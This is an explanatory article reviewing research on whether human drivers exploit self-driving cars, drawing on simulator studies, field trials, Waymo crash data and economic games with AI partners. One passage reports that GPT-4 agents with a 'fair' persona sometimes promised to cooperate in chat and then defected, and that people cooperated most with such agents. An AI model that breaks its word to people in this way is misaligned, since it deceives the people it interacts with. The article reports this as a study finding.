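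Drivers accepted slightly shorter gaps when AVs made up 80% of the traffic than when they made up 20%, averaging 4.42 seconds rather than 4.62. At 20 mph, the difference is less than two metres. But drivers did not favour gaps in front of AVs. When AVs made up 20% of the traffic, 18% of the drivers who entered a gap pulled out in front of one, compared with 82% when AVs made up 80%. The gaps they accepted were also no shorter in front of AVs than in front of human drivers. Drivers may have felt safer in traffic that was mostly AVs, but they do not seem to have exploited individual AVs.

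In a second task, the same people had to overtake a slow vehicle on a dual carriageway while another car approached in the overtaking lane. They pulled out in front of it in 36 of 240 drives (15%) when it was an AV and in 9 of 120 (7.5%) when it was human-driven. This looks more like exploitation, but TRL considered the numbers too small for a robust test, and four drivers accounted for 19 of the 45 cases. One of the four pulled out in front of the AV every time and never in front of the human driver. He explained that AVs "dropped back when you pull out", although TRL had programmed both kinds of car to slow down.

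TRL's participants described themselves as patient and careful drivers, and they had no reason to hurry. In a 2019 experiment, Trende and colleagues found that drivers under time pressure were more likely to accept a gap in front of an AV than in front of a human driver. The difference was not significant without time pressure.

Some of the same researchers ran another study, this time with brain recordings. In *Investigating Differences in Behavior and Brain in Human-Human and Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interactions*, Unni, Trende and colleagues (2022) analysed data from 12 drivers in their twenties, who each turned left through oncoming traffic at 100 simulated junctions. Drivers earned a euro for each block of ten junctions they finished within five and a half minutes without risky manoeuvres. The AVs were yellow and had nobody inside. The researchers told drivers that AVs were programmed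 to avoid collisions and braked faster than people, but all the cars behaved alike.

Drivers were as likely to accept as to reject a gap of 3.09 seconds in front of an AV, and the equivalent gap in front of a human driver was 3.08 seconds. Yet seven of the 12 drivers said afterwards that they preferred turning in front of AVs.

Acceptance did, however, rise more sharply with gap length for AVs, going from 5% to 95% over a range of 0.65 seconds, compared with 4.17 seconds for human drivers. Unni and colleagues take this to mean that drivers felt more certain about AVs. Their fitted curves imply that drivers would take a 3.5-second gap about 98% of the time in front of an AV and 64% of the time in front of a human. For a 2.5-second gap, the figures are below 1% and about 31%. If drivers had been relying on AVs to brake, they should have taken more of these short gaps in front of AVs. The curves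 are uncertain, however, because only 15% of the cars were AVs and the experiment included few gaps longer than three seconds.

The researchers could tell from the brain recordings, with 67% accuracy, whether a driver was turning in front of an AV or a human driver, when guessing would give about 50%. The largest differences were in brain areas involved in weighing decisions. But the AVs were also the only yellow cars and were much rarer than the human-driven ones, so their colour or novelty may explain some of the difference.

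Wang and colleagues cite a simulation experiment by Sun, Ge and Qu (2024) that found a stronger effect. Its drivers gave way more readily to human drivers than to AVs.

### Are aggressive drivers the ones to worry about?

An average can hide a minority of drivers who exploit AVs. In *Driver-Automated Vehicle Interaction in Mixed Traffic*, Ma and Zhang used a questionnaire to select 12 aggressive, 12 moderate and 12 defensive drivers. The pandemic prevented the simulator experiment they had planned, so participants watched recorded clips online and chose what they would do.

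In the first six scenarios, participants followed an AV or a human-driven car. The odds that they would do something other than follow, such as overtake, change lanes or honk, were 4.6 times as high behind the AV. But the AV also drove differently. For example, it waited three seconds after a light turned green and stopped at a yellow light that the human driver went through. Participants may have been reacting to the delay rather than to software driving the car.

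The other four scenarios were a fairer comparison because the AV and the human-driven car moved identically, and Ma and Zhang stopped each clip before the other car showed what it would do. Across all 36 drivers, the type of car made no significant difference (p = 0.19). Among the aggressive drivers alone, the odds of choosing the pushier option were 2.6 times as high with an AV (p = 0.04). Ma and Zhang conclude that aggressive drivers are more likely to take advantage of AVs.

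This evidence is suggestive but thin. One group of 12 showed a significant result and the other two did not, but that does not establish that the groups differ, and the direct test of that difference was not significant (p = 0.34). Some of the "aggressive" choices were also ordinary. Two of the four scenarios involved turning left in front of a car approaching at 45 mph from 457 or 662 feet away, which leaves about seven or ten seconds, while drivers in Unni's study often turned through gaps of three seconds.

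A driver's own habits mattered more than whether the other car was automated. Even when the other car had a human driver, the odds of a pushy choice were five times as high for aggressive drivers as for defensive ones. An AV company should therefore expect much of the pushy driving its cars encounter to come from people who also drive that way around human drivers.

### From an answer to an action

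People answering a questionnaire don't risk a crash. In the game of chicken, a realistic crash penalty raised the threshold for pushing from a 40% chance that the other side will yield to about 97%. A driver who thinks that a human would yield 30% of the time and an AV 90% of the time should therefore push against only the AV when answering a survey, but wait for both on the road. This means that a real difference in what people believe about AVs can affect survey answers without affecting behavior in traffic. Simulators have the same weakness, since drivers in Unni's study could lose at most a small bonus by taking a risk.

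Embarrassment may distort the comparison too. People tend to play down their own bad driving, and they probably find it easier to admit being rude to a machine than to a person. If so, some of the extra bullying reported in the 2020 survey reflects candour rather than a difference in behaviour. He and colleagues suspect that their participants in Wuhan described their driving as more cautious than it is.

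Many of these results also depend on what researchers told or showed people about AVs. Unni's participants heard that AVs avoid collisions, and Ma and Zhang's participants first watched AVs hesitate at green lights. Liu uses an imaginary example in which a driver plans to overtake all the time because "the automated car will be sticking to the rules". Such studies can show how people would treat a hesitant, law-abiding car, but companies can program AVs to take their turn promptly, and drivers may respond to those quite differently.

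Few participants had their own experience of AVs to compare with these descriptions. In the 2016 survey, 60% said they did not know enough about driverless cars. TRL likewise concluded that drivers did not yet know enough about AVs to treat them differently, and expected that some might adapt as AVs became more common. Drivers could exploit AVs more if they find that AVs always stop, or less if AVs assert their right of way. A simulator session lasts an hour or two, whereas commuters who meet the same driverless taxis every day have months to learn how they behave.

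## How drivers behave around self-driving cars on real roads

In 2019, researchers drove a Cadillac around a loop of highways in Maryland, sometimes with "self-driving" written on its sides and sometimes without, and recorded how other drivers treated it. NHTSA published the results in June 2026 in *Conventional Vehicle Driver and Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Interactions*, by Jenness, Benedick and colleagues. The researchers told the other drivers nothing about AVs, and any crash would have been real.

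### A Cadillac dressed as an AV

The car was a 2018 Cadillac CT6 with Super Cruise, a driver-assistance system that steers and controls speed on some highways. To make it look like an AV, the researchers put the words "self-driving" and "automated vehicle" on its sides and rear and mounted an equipment pod on its roof. An illuminated sign on the pod read either "Automation ON" or "Automation OFF". On other trips the car had no signs or pod.

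The same researcher drove every trip, in one of two styles. In the automated style, Super Cruise was on, the car kept strictly to the speed limit, and the driver's hands stayed out of sight below the wheel. In the manual style, the driver held the wheel high up, matched the speed of traffic up to 5 mph over the limit, and let the speed vary a little. The researcher made eight trips with each combination of the three appearances and two styles, for a total of 48. This design let the researchers separate the effect of the label from the effect of the driving.

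The driver wore sunglasses, avoided eye contact and mostly kept to the right-hand lane. A second researcher sat behind tinted glass and noted the expressions and gestures of people passing on the left, while cameras and sensors recorded the traffic. Jenness and colleagues counted drivers as tailgating if they stayed less than one second behind for at least 20 seconds, and counted a lane change as a cut-in if it put one vehicle within 0.6 seconds in front of another, about 15 metres at 55 mph.

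The table combines the two driving styles.

| | No label | "Automation OFF" | "Automation ON" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passing drivers who looked at the car for over two seconds | 35 of 1,200 (2.9%) | 354 of 1,246 (28.4%) | 404 of 1,312 (30.8%) |
| Passing drivers who moved a lane further away | 31 of 1,231 (2.5%) | 54 of 1,300 (4.2%) | 74 of 1,386 (5.3%) |
| Following drivers who tailgated | 75 of 675 (11.1%) | 105 of 743 (14.1%) | 72 of 705 (10.2%) |
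| Drivers entering the lane ahead who cut in | 51 of 431 (11.8%) | 58 of 455 (12.7%) | 59 of 414 (14.3%) |

The label attracted attention. The observer noted 137 surprised faces beside the labelled car and one beside the unlabelled car, and people in 28 passing vehicles seemed to be taking photos or videos. Drivers also took longer to pass the labelled car, staying in view of the side camera for 5.5 to 6.0 seconds on average, compared with about 4.5 seconds when the car had no label.

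Drivers moved to a lane further away more often when passing the labelled car (128 of 2,686, or 4.8%) than when passing the unlabelled car (31 of 1,231, or 2.5%). Someone hoping to take advantage of an AV would have little reason to move away.

Neither tailgating nor cut-ins differed significantly between the labelled and unlabelled car. Cut-ins were slightly more common with the label (13.5% against 11.8%), but the difference could easily be chance. The counts are also compatible with a true increase of about five percentage points, so the study doesn't rule out that drivers take modest advantage of the labelled car.

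Drivers tailgated less when the car's sign read "Automation ON" than when it read "Automation OFF", the opposite of what one would expect if they were exploiting AVs. Jenness and colleagues take this as evidence that drivers responded to the sign's meaning, since the car looked equally strange in both cases. However, drivers tailgated the unlabelled car about as often as the "ON" car, so it was the "OFF" sign that coincided with more tailgating, for no obvious reason. This may be chance, because the researchers ran more than two dozen significance tests. Each sign was also on the road for only 16 trips, so a few trips in heavy traffic could have produced the difference.

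Drivers tailgated the self-driving car about as often when it kept to the speed limit (11.6% of cases) as when it went a little faster (12.2%), but they changed lanes more often around the slower car. All the trips took place between 9:30 a.m. and 3:30 p.m., so the result may not hold for commuters in a hurry.

### Why Maryland is a weak test of exploitation

Drivers on a highway seldom dispute who goes first because each has a lane, and the Cadillac spent most of its time in the slowest one. At a four-way stop or a narrow merge, other drivers would have had many more chances to go ahead of it out of turn.

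A person also sat behind the wheel on every trip, so anyone close enough to see inside had some reason to doubt the sign, especially on the "Automation ON" trips when the driver's hands were visible.

The label was also new to drivers. In 2019 no company was testing AVs in Maryland or the Washington area, and Jenness and colleagues think that almost none of these drivers had met one before or had a chance to learn whether it would give way. The results were seven years old when NHTSA published them, and by then people in several American cities were sharing the road with driverless taxis every day.

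The observer knew which sign was showing, so they may have seen more surprise when they expected it. Sensors measured the tailgating and cut-ins, so those figures do not have this problem.

### What real AVs have recorded

An AV's sensors track the vehicles around it, and the people driving them usually don't know that anyone will study their driving. Waymo, known as Google's self-driving car project until 2016, has published many recordings of this kind. *Sharing the Road* (Huang, Wen et al., 2022) used them to compare 229 cases of a driver following a Waymo vehicle on a highway with 1,246 cases of a driver following a human-driven vehicle.

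Below about 42 km/h, drivers left less space behind the Waymo than behind a human driver. Above about 103 km/h they left more, and in between there was no clear difference. Drivers passing a Waymo also left 0.78 metres more room to the side, although this figure comes from only 37 passes of Waymos and 26 of other cars. The extra room at high speed fits the caution seen in Maryland. Huang and colleagues suggest that people may be curious about AVs and may feel that following one closely in slow traffic is safe enough.

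Several studies have found that drivers leave shorter gaps behind AVs. Jiao, Li and colleagues (2024) argue in *Beyond behavioural change* that this may happen even if drivers don't treat AVs differently. For example, a car that holds a steady speed is easier to follow closely than one whose driver keeps speeding up and slowing down.

Cut-ins are a more direct test, because a driver who cuts in may be counting on the car behind to brake. Alhuraish, Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles*, found 706 cut-ins ahead of Waymos and 3,172 ahead of human-driven cars nearby. The median gap was 7.58 metres ahead of a Waymo and 9.57 metres ahead of a human-driven car. The difference persisted when they compared cars at similar speeds. They suggest that some drivers exploit the AV on purpose, while others have noticed that it brakes reliably and so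 need less space to feel safe.

Other figures in the study make exploitation a less likely explanation. Cut-ins with under five metres to spare made up 9.1% of those ahead of Waymos and 14.4% of those ahead of human drivers. The cars cutting in were typically going 6.9 km/h faster than the Waymo behind them, compared with 3.8 km/h faster than a human driver. Alhuraish and colleagues see the larger figure as a sign that drivers expect the AV to accommodate them, but a faster car also pulls away from the one it has just cut in front of. At those speed differences, the gap grows by 1.9 metres per second ahead of the Waymo and 1.1 metres per second ahead of the human driver, so most of the difference between the two gaps is gone after two seconds.

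The measurements are also inconsistent. When cars cut in ahead of Waymos, the median smallest distance during the manoeuvre was 12.1 metres, which is larger than the median gap when the car entered the lane. That is impossible under the paper's definitions. Alhuraish and colleagues also acknowledge that Waymos leave more space in front than human drivers do, which may make close cut-ins easier.

Chung, Talebpour and Hamdar (2025), in *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic*, searched 7,636 lane changes in Waymo's recordings for social dilemmas, in which a driver can gain by being selfish although both would do better by cooperating. They estimated that about 4% of lane changes posed such a dilemma for the driver changing lanes and 11% for the driver behind. The game of chicken was rare. They present these estimates mainly as a demonstration of their method, because Waymo's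 data contain inaccuracies. If the estimates are roughly right, most lane changes involve little conflict between drivers, and a study of lane changes will not find much exploitation even if people are willing to exploit AVs.

### Two companies' cars at all-way stops

Drivers have more to negotiate at junctions. In *Automated Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersections*, Rahmani, Calvert and colleagues (2024) examined about 2,600 encounters at all-way stops, the kind of junction where Google's car got stuck in 2009. The encounters came from recordings made by Waymo and by Lyft, a ride-hailing company that was developing its own AVs.

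The Lyft cars were much more hesitant than the Waymos. When a human driver crossed first, a Waymo reached the point where their paths met 5.3 seconds later on average, and a Lyft 7.4 seconds later. Human drivers took 4.1 seconds in the Waymo recordings and 4.7 seconds in the Lyft recordings.

Rahmani and colleagues also calculated, moment by moment, which car would arrive first if both kept their current speed. Human drivers who went ahead of a Lyft had often been on course to arrive second, which was less common with Waymos. The researchers conclude that people took advantage of the Lyft cars more often, probably because those cars drove cautiously.

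The order can change because the human speeds up to take the AV's turn or because the AV slows down and gives up its turn. Only the first is clearly exploitation. The braking figures suggest that drivers did not force the Lyft cars to stop hard. At crossings, a Lyft going second needed to brake at no more than 0.65 metres per second squared on average, which is very gentle and close to the 0.61 for a human going second. The figure for Waymos was 0.39.

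Both companies' cars had conspicuous sensors on their roofs, so other drivers could recognise either as an AV, but Waymos did not have the same trouble as Lyft's cars with people pushing in. This suggests that the way an AV drives matters more than how it looks. Location may also explain some of the difference, because all the Lyft recordings came from Palo Alto in California and Waymo's came from six cities.

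### Why people drive into the back of AVs

Human drivers rear-ended Google's cars in 12 of the project's first 16 minor accidents, according to Fortune, which gave overcautious driving as a possible reason. Chris Urmson, who led the project, had said that the cars were "a little more cautious than they need to be". However, the software was in control in only 11 of 16 crashes up to October 2015, according to a count cited in *Comparison of Automated Vehicle Struck-from-Behind Crash Rates with National Rates* (Goodall, 2021). If these are the same 16, a person was driving the Google car in at least one of the rear-end crashes.

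A high share of rear-end crashes can also be misleading. Suppose human drivers have ten crashes over some distance, and in three of them another car hits them from behind. An AV that has the same three crashes but avoids the other seven will have a rear-end share of 100%, although people hit it from behind no more often. Researchers need the number of rear-end crashes per mile to find out whether people hit AVs from behind more often than they hit other cars.

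Other drivers hit AVs from behind 17.2 times per million miles, compared with 3.6 times for human-driven cars. Goodall calculated these rates from the reports that companies testing AVs in California had to file between 2014 and 2020, and from a study that recorded more than 3,500 Americans driving their own cars. Both sources include bumps too minor for anyone to call the police.

Much of this difference may come from the streets where companies test. In business and industrial areas, the rate for human drivers rose to 7.6. Waymo, testing mostly in suburban Mountain View, had a rate of 10.4, which is not significantly different. Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that tested in downtown San Francisco, had a rate of 43.6. Goodall could not tell how much of that was due to the city's dense traffic.

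The difference was clearest when the car in front was stopped. Drivers hit stopped AVs 8.9 times per million miles, compared with 1.8 for stopped human-driven cars in business and industrial areas. For moving cars the figures were 8.4 and 6.5, and the difference was not significant. Goodall concludes that if the AVs' behaviour played a part, where and when they stopped probably mattered more than harsh braking.

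A driver can rear-end an AV that is waiting to turn right at a red light. The driver sees a gap in the traffic, expects the AV to take it, and moves forward while still looking left, but the AV keeps waiting. The driver has misread the AV and gains nothing from the crash, so this is a failure of legibility rather than exploitation.

Drivers who exploit AVs could still cause some rear-end crashes indirectly. If one pushes in and the AV brakes, the driver behind may hit it. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* (2026) describes a possible case involving Zoox, Amazon's self-driving subsidiary. A Zoox vehicle waiting to turn left braked because a car in the opposite turning lane "accelerated abruptly", and the driver behind ran into it. The report does not establish whether the oncoming driver was trying to go first or expected the Zoox to yield.

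Newer figures look better for AVs. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) covers about 50 million miles driven by Waymos with no human driver from 2021 to 2024. In two-vehicle crashes, other drivers hit them from behind 13 times, or 0.26 times per million miles, which is 40% below the rate for human drivers in the same areas. With so few crashes, the true rate could be anywhere from 65% lower to 3% higher than the human rate. Waymo reports a 41% reduction in front-to-rear crashes serious enough to set off an airbag.

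The problem Goodall found may persist despite these figures. Teoh and colleagues counted only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, which excluded 209 of the 262 front-to-rear crashes in their data on AVs from all companies. Drivers may still bump AVs lightly more often than they bump each other, but police records can't show whether they do, because people rarely report such bumps between ordinary cars.

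Stopping in the wrong place can also have serious consequences. Understanding AI reviewed 78 crashes between August 2025 and March 2026 that involved a driverless Waymo and caused an injury or set off an airbag. In 48 of them, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind, and in 24 of those, the Waymo had stopped at a sign or a light, where drivers should expect a car to stop. But one Waymo that was not supposed to use freeways entered one by mistake near the Golden Gate Bridge and stopped in the right lane just past an entrance ramp. Four vehicles got round it. The fifth swerved into a pickup truck, which crashed through a railing and fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Its two passengers complained of back pain.

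### Should an AV be marked?

Marketplace's *Would British drivers challenge Volvo's autonomous vehicles on purpose?* (2016) reported that Volvo planned to put 100 self-driving cars on the road in London by 2018 and leave them unmarked so that people would not bully them. Erik Coelingh, a senior engineer at Volvo, was "pretty sure that people will challenge them if they are marked", according to Discover's *Volvo Fears Human Drivers Will Bully Driverless Cars*. He expected some people to brake hard in front of the cars or get in their way. According to Highways Magazine, he said comparing marked and unmarked cars would be scientifically interesting.

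Jenness and colleagues made nearly that comparison in Maryland and found no clear increase in cut-ins or tailgating when the car was labelled. They did not count drivers who braked on purpose in front of it. Waymos are easy to recognise, and one of the 78 serious crashes came close to what Coelingh feared. An SUV cut off a Waymo, and when the Waymo stopped, the SUV backed into it twice. Waymos covered an estimated 100 million miles in that period, so serious attacks like this seem very rare, though milder harassment would not appear in these reports.

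Recognising an AV sometimes changes how people drive. Chung and colleagues cite a field experiment by Zhao and colleagues in which drivers followed an AV differently only when they could identify it by sight. Rahmani and colleagues add that only drivers who trusted AVs followed the AV more closely.

What drivers expect an AV to do seems to matter more than whether it is labelled as one. *In the driver's mind* (2024) found that people in an experiment overtook as readily when the oncoming car was an AV as when it had a human driver. The researchers had not told participants how the AV would behave. They point out that drivers accepted shorter gaps in front of AVs in two earlier studies that gave this information, and that three studies without it found no significant difference. A label may therefore do little until drivers have learned what to expect from AVs. After that, leaving an AV unmarked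 may not help for long, since regular commuters could recognise a hesitant car by how it drives.

Other people also have reasons to want to know when nobody in a car is watching the road. A pedestrian may wait for a nod from the person in the driver's seat, and another driver may wave that person through. If an AV blocks a street or breaks a traffic law, witnesses need to know it was an AV to complain to the right company. These reasons are strongest at junctions and crossings, where people would otherwise look to a driver for a signal.

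Turquoise marker lamps, which light up while the software is driving, would be a more discreet way to give much the same information as the Maryland sign. Drivers there did not treat the "ON" car significantly worse than the "OFF" car in tailgating or cut-ins, which is mildly encouraging. But people would have to learn what a turquoise lamp means, whereas anyone can read "Automation ON".

The clearest drawback of the label in Maryland was distraction. Three in ten passing drivers looked at the labelled car for more than two seconds, and earlier research has linked glances that long away from the road to a higher crash risk. A small lamp would probably attract less attention than lettering along a car's side, and people will stare less as AVs become familiar.

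Putting the same mark on every company's AVs could also mislead people, because different companies' cars drive differently. Rahmani and colleagues warn that drivers who meet AVs from several companies may form inconsistent expectations. Someone used to Lyft's hesitant cars might see the same turquoise lamp on a Waymo, assume it would wait, and pull out in front of it.

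## Economic games in which people exploit a cooperative machine

A driver who cuts in close ahead of a Waymo may be exploiting it, may trust its brakes, or may not have noticed what kind of car it is. Road recordings rarely show which explanation is right. Economic games can distinguish them because players know whether their partner is a person or a program, play for real money, and tell the researchers what they expect the partner to do.

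Karpus and colleagues ran nine such experiments with 1,975 people in the United States, recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each person played one game, once, with an anonymous partner. Everyone earned 50 cents for taking part and up to $2 more from the game, at 2 cents a point. The options were labelled only with symbols.

The AI partner was a very simple program that cooperated as often as people had cooperated with each other in the same role. In most of the experiments, the researchers told participants that the AI was being developed to be sensitive to the outcomes of its decisions, much as people are. This was true in the sense that its cooperation rate matched people's, and the description gave participants no reason to expect that the AI would be easy to exploit.

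### Distrust or exploitation

Earlier experiments had found that people cooperate less with machines than with each other, and Karpus and colleagues tested two explanations. One is that people distrust machines, expecting them to act selfishly, and so protect themselves. The other, which the researchers call algorithm exploitation, is that people expect a machine to cooperate and are readier to take advantage of it than of a person. The difference matters to an AV company because showing that its cars reliably give way can win over drivers who distrust them, but will make matters worse if drivers are exploiting them.

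In the Trust game, the first player can either end the game immediately, leaving both players with 30 points, or let the second player decide. The second player then chooses either 70 points each, or 100 for themselves and none for the first player. Letting the second player decide makes sense only if the first player expects them to choose the even split.

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players choose at the same time. Each gets 70 points if both cooperate and 30 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 100 and the other player gets nothing. Chicken had the payoffs given earlier, and giving way was the cooperative choice. The table also includes the Stag Hunt, another game in which both players choose at the same time.

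| Game | Cooperated with a human | Cooperated with an AI | Expected a human to cooperate | Expected an AI to cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, first player | 73 of 98 (74%) | 80 of 103 (78%) | 56% | 55% |
| Trust, second player | 55 of 73 (75%) | 26 of 77 (34%) | 79% | 83% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 49 of 100 (49%) | 36 of 101 (36%) | 59% | 52% |
| Chicken | 72 of 104 (69%) | 56 of 100 (56%) | 67% | 70% |
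| Stag Hunt | 90 of 105 (86%) | 80 of 100 (80%) | 78% | 79% |

People expected about as much cooperation from the AI as from a human in every game, which suggests that they did not distrust it. First players in the Trust game were also as willing to trust an AI with their money as to trust a human. But among second players, who already knew that their partner had trusted them, three-quarters repaid a human and only a third repaid an AI.

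Behavior in Chicken also counts against distrust as the explanation. A player who expects the other side to push earns 20 points by giving way and 0 by pushing, so people who distrusted the AI should have given way to it more often than to a human. Players instead gave way to the AI less often. Among those who expected their partner to give way, 73% gave way to a human and 57% to an AI.

Giving way in this game was a small act of generosity. Against a partner who yields 69% of the time, pushing earns 69 points on average and giving way earns 54.5, a difference worth 29 cents. Most people gave way whether their partner was a human or a machine, but more of them did so for a human.

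The evidence is much stronger for Trust than for the other two games. Karpus and colleagues used one-tailed tests, which look for a difference only in the predicted direction. With the more usual two-tailed test, the differences in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken would narrowly miss the conventional 5% threshold for significance, while the difference in Trust would still pass it by a wide margin.

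### Gaining from the machine or beating it

In some games, someone who defects against a cooperative AI both earns more money and ends up ahead of the AI, so people may defect for the money or just because they like beating machines. The Stag Hunt separates these two motives. If both players cooperate, each gets 100 points. A player who defects gets 50 whatever the other does, and a cooperator whose partner defects gets nothing. Someone who expects the AI to cooperate can therefore beat it by 50 points to 0, but only by giving up the extra 50 points they would get by cooperating.

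Few people did so. Cooperation was 80% with the AI and 86% with a human, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Among participants who expected their partner to cooperate, the rates were 91% and 98%, and Karpus and colleagues attribute that gap to participants' lower confidence in their predictions about the AI. Participants may still have had a slight wish to beat the machine, but that could hardly explain the 41-percentage-point gap among second players in the Trust game.

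People cooperate with a machine when it benefits them. The reasons they gave for cooperating fit this, since they were more likely to mention their own interests when their partner was an AI and both players' interests when their partner was a human.

Karpus and colleagues then repeated the Trust and Chicken games with 636 more people, changing how they described the AI. They told half the participants that its earnings would go to the institution it represented, and told the other half nothing about how it reasoned. Second players in the Trust game still exploited the AI, but in Chicken more people gave way to it than before. The researchers attribute this change partly to weaker exploitation and partly to greater caution and goodwill during the COVID-19 pandemic. Chicken most resembles two drivers disputing a junction, so it matters that exploitation in that game was modest at first and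 weaker when the experiment was repeated.

### Guilt

In the Trust game, the first player may hand over the decision in the hope of turning 30 points into 70, so a second player who keeps everything can reason that nobody did them a favour. The ninth experiment removed this excuse with a new game called Reciprocity. A participant first decided whether to continue or stop. If they continued, their partner faced the same choice but could not earn more by continuing. A partner who continued therefore took a risk purely for the participant's benefit. The participant then either took all four stars, worth 50 cents each, or shared them equally.

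Of the participants who reached the last step, 21 of 49 (43%) shared with a human and 11 of 51 (22%) shared with an AI. Those who kept everything felt significantly less guilty when their partner was an AI. Karpus said in a statement from his university, LMU's *Philosophy* (2025), that "cutting off a robot in traffic doesn't hurt its feelings".

The later study with Japan measured this in the Trust game and the Prisoner's Dilemma. Americans who had exploited a cooperative partner rated their guilt from 0 to 6, averaging 1.5 if the partner was human and 0.7 if it was an AI. Even those who exploited a person felt rather little guilt, but the people most prone to guilt had presumably cooperated and so were never asked how it felt to exploit anyone. In the Trust game, only a quarter of second players exploited a human, compared with two-thirds who exploited an AI. If those who exploited a human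 were less prone to guilt than most people and still felt worse than those who exploited an AI, the gap in the whole population is probably larger.

The researchers asked about guilt after showing participants the result, so they cannot tell whether the prospect of guilt had stopped anyone from being selfish. Karpus and colleagues also consider that people may dislike ending up richer than another person but not mind ending up richer than a program. Or people may value cooperation as a mutual sacrifice, in which each person weighs their own interests against the other's. Most people think a machine that cooperates is just doing what its programmers built it to do. On that view, a driver owes nothing to an AV that lets them in, because the AV has given nothing up.

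In experiments with more than 6,000 participants, however, people gave up their own money to punish unfair machines as often as they did to punish unfair humans (Dolan, 2026, *We'll pay to get revenge on an algorithm*). An AV that pushed in could therefore still anger other drivers, even if those drivers would feel no guilt about pushing in front of it.

### Japan and the United States

In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) had 600 people in Japan play the Trust game and the Prisoner's Dilemma in the summer of 2021, with translated instructions and similar payments. They compared these players' choices with those of the Americans who had played the same games earlier.

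| Share who cooperated | Japan, with a human | Japan, with an AI | US, with a human | US, with an AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust, second player | 66% | 56% | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 41% | 42% | 49% | 36% |

People in the two countries treated humans similarly, but the Japanese treated the AI much better than the Americans did. Japanese participants who exploited an AI rated their guilt at 2.5 on average, compared with 0.7 for Americans, and felt about as guilty as those who had exploited a human. The researchers speculate that the difference reflects a belief that robots can have emotions, which surveys have found to be more common in Japan than in the United States. They also speculate that Japanese participants cared more about their reputation, or pictured a person who stood to gain from the AI's success.

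The researchers describe exploitation of AI as "absent in Japan", which is stronger than their data allow. Across both games, 61% of the relevant Japanese participants cooperated with an AI and 69% with a human. The difference was not significant, but the study had only a 23% chance of detecting a true gap of that size. The results do support a smaller gap in Japan than in the United States, mostly because of the Trust game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the difference between the countries was not significant (p = 0.33).

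Karpus and his colleagues suggest that if such games predict behaviour on the road, driverless taxis will catch on in Tokyo before New York. Regulators, costs and street layouts will probably matter more than drivers' courtesy. The result also does not extend to East Asia as a whole, since Chinese drivers in the 2020 survey by Liu and colleagues reported a greater intention to bully AVs than to bully human drivers.

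### When the machine plays for a person

Most AVs carry someone or deliver something for someone, so a driver who makes an AV wait usually makes a person wait too. In most of Karpus's games nobody received the AI's winnings, and in the version where someone did, the beneficiary was a remote institution.

Barreda-Tarrazona, Jaramillo-Gutiérrez and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting the machine*, tested an artificial agent that played on behalf of a human. Participants played the Prisoner's Dilemma both as a single game and for a fixed number of rounds with the same partner. They cooperated as readily with the agent as with a person in the single games, but less readily in the repeated games. The researchers also asked participants what they expected their partner to do, and defined exploitation as defecting while expecting the partner to cooperate. Participants exploited the agent more often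 than they exploited a person, even though the agent was playing for a human.

The result for single games conflicts with what Karpus and colleagues found in the United States. The human beneficiary may be one reason, since the 2025 paper on Japan cites experiments in which people shared more with a computer when they knew its payoff determined another person's payment. The participants also came from different places, and the American gap in the Prisoner's Dilemma was not large.

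The repeated games may be more relevant to roads, because commuters meet the same company's software many times. If they become more willing to exploit it as they get used to it, studies of first encounters, such as the one in Maryland, will miss the effect.

A person who relies on a machine may also seem more remote. *Cooperation and coordination when others may use AI* (Kube, 2026) describes an experiment in which people who could not use AI contributed less to a shared pot when they knew that other group members might consult it. They also saw those members as more socially distant. The AI could only advise the players, whereas an AV's passenger makes no driving decisions at all and is therefore even more detached.

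### Machines that people do repay

Psychologists call people's tendency to cooperate less with machines than with other people the "machine penalty". Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents*, tried to remove it by changing how the machine behaves. They recruited 1,152 students in three Chinese cities to play ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma and told them they would have a new partner each round. Before choosing, partners exchanged four chat messages. Some students played with each other and the rest with agents built on OpenAI's language model GPT-4.

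The researchers gave the agents three personas. The cooperative agent aimed to help its human partner, and the selfish agent looked after itself. The fair agent balanced its own interest against the common interest, with a slight preference for its own. The researchers did not instruct any of the agents to cooperate, defect or keep promises.

Students cooperated with the fair agents about as often as with each other, even when they knew they were dealing with a machine. They cooperated significantly less with both the selfish agents and the cooperative ones, which always kept their word. They rated the cooperative agents as more trustworthy, likable and fair than human partners, but took advantage of them more often.

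The fair agents occasionally promised to cooperate and then defected, mostly to avoid a risk or an unequal result. Across all the agents, people cooperated most with those that broke a few promises and least with those that broke many. This is a correlation, because the researchers did not vary promise-breaking separately from the rest of an agent's personality. The fair agents may have done well because of what they wrote in the chat.

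Fear of losing out cannot explain the result, because a selfish player in a Prisoner's Dilemma earns more by defecting whatever the partner does. The researchers propose that the fair agents evoked a norm. They paid students a bonus for correctly guessing how often others in the same situation cooperated. Students who met fair agents gave the highest estimates, while those who met cooperative agents were split between expecting others to repay the kindness and expecting them to exploit it. Students' beliefs about what was normal predicted their own choices better than anything else the researchers measured.

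An AV could borrow only part of this. When the agent broke a promise in the chat, a student lost some points, but an AV that slowed to let a driver through and then went first might hit the car it had invited out. An AV can still put some weight on its own interests, as the fair agent did, without deceiving anyone, by taking its turn when it has one. This would also give drivers a selfish reason to yield, since pushing against a car that may not give way risks a crash.

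Communication alone may be enough to get people to cooperate when they meet the same machine repeatedly. Anwar and Georgalos (2026), in *Playing Against the Machine*, had 234 people play repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas with GPT-5.2, a later OpenAI model, without telling them which round would be the last. Without chat, people cooperated 49% of the time. A conversation before the first round raised this to 84%, and chatting before every round added less than one percentage point. With chat, people cooperated with the AI at least as much as with a human. They tended to match a human partner's choices but to keep cooperating with the AI whatever it chose.

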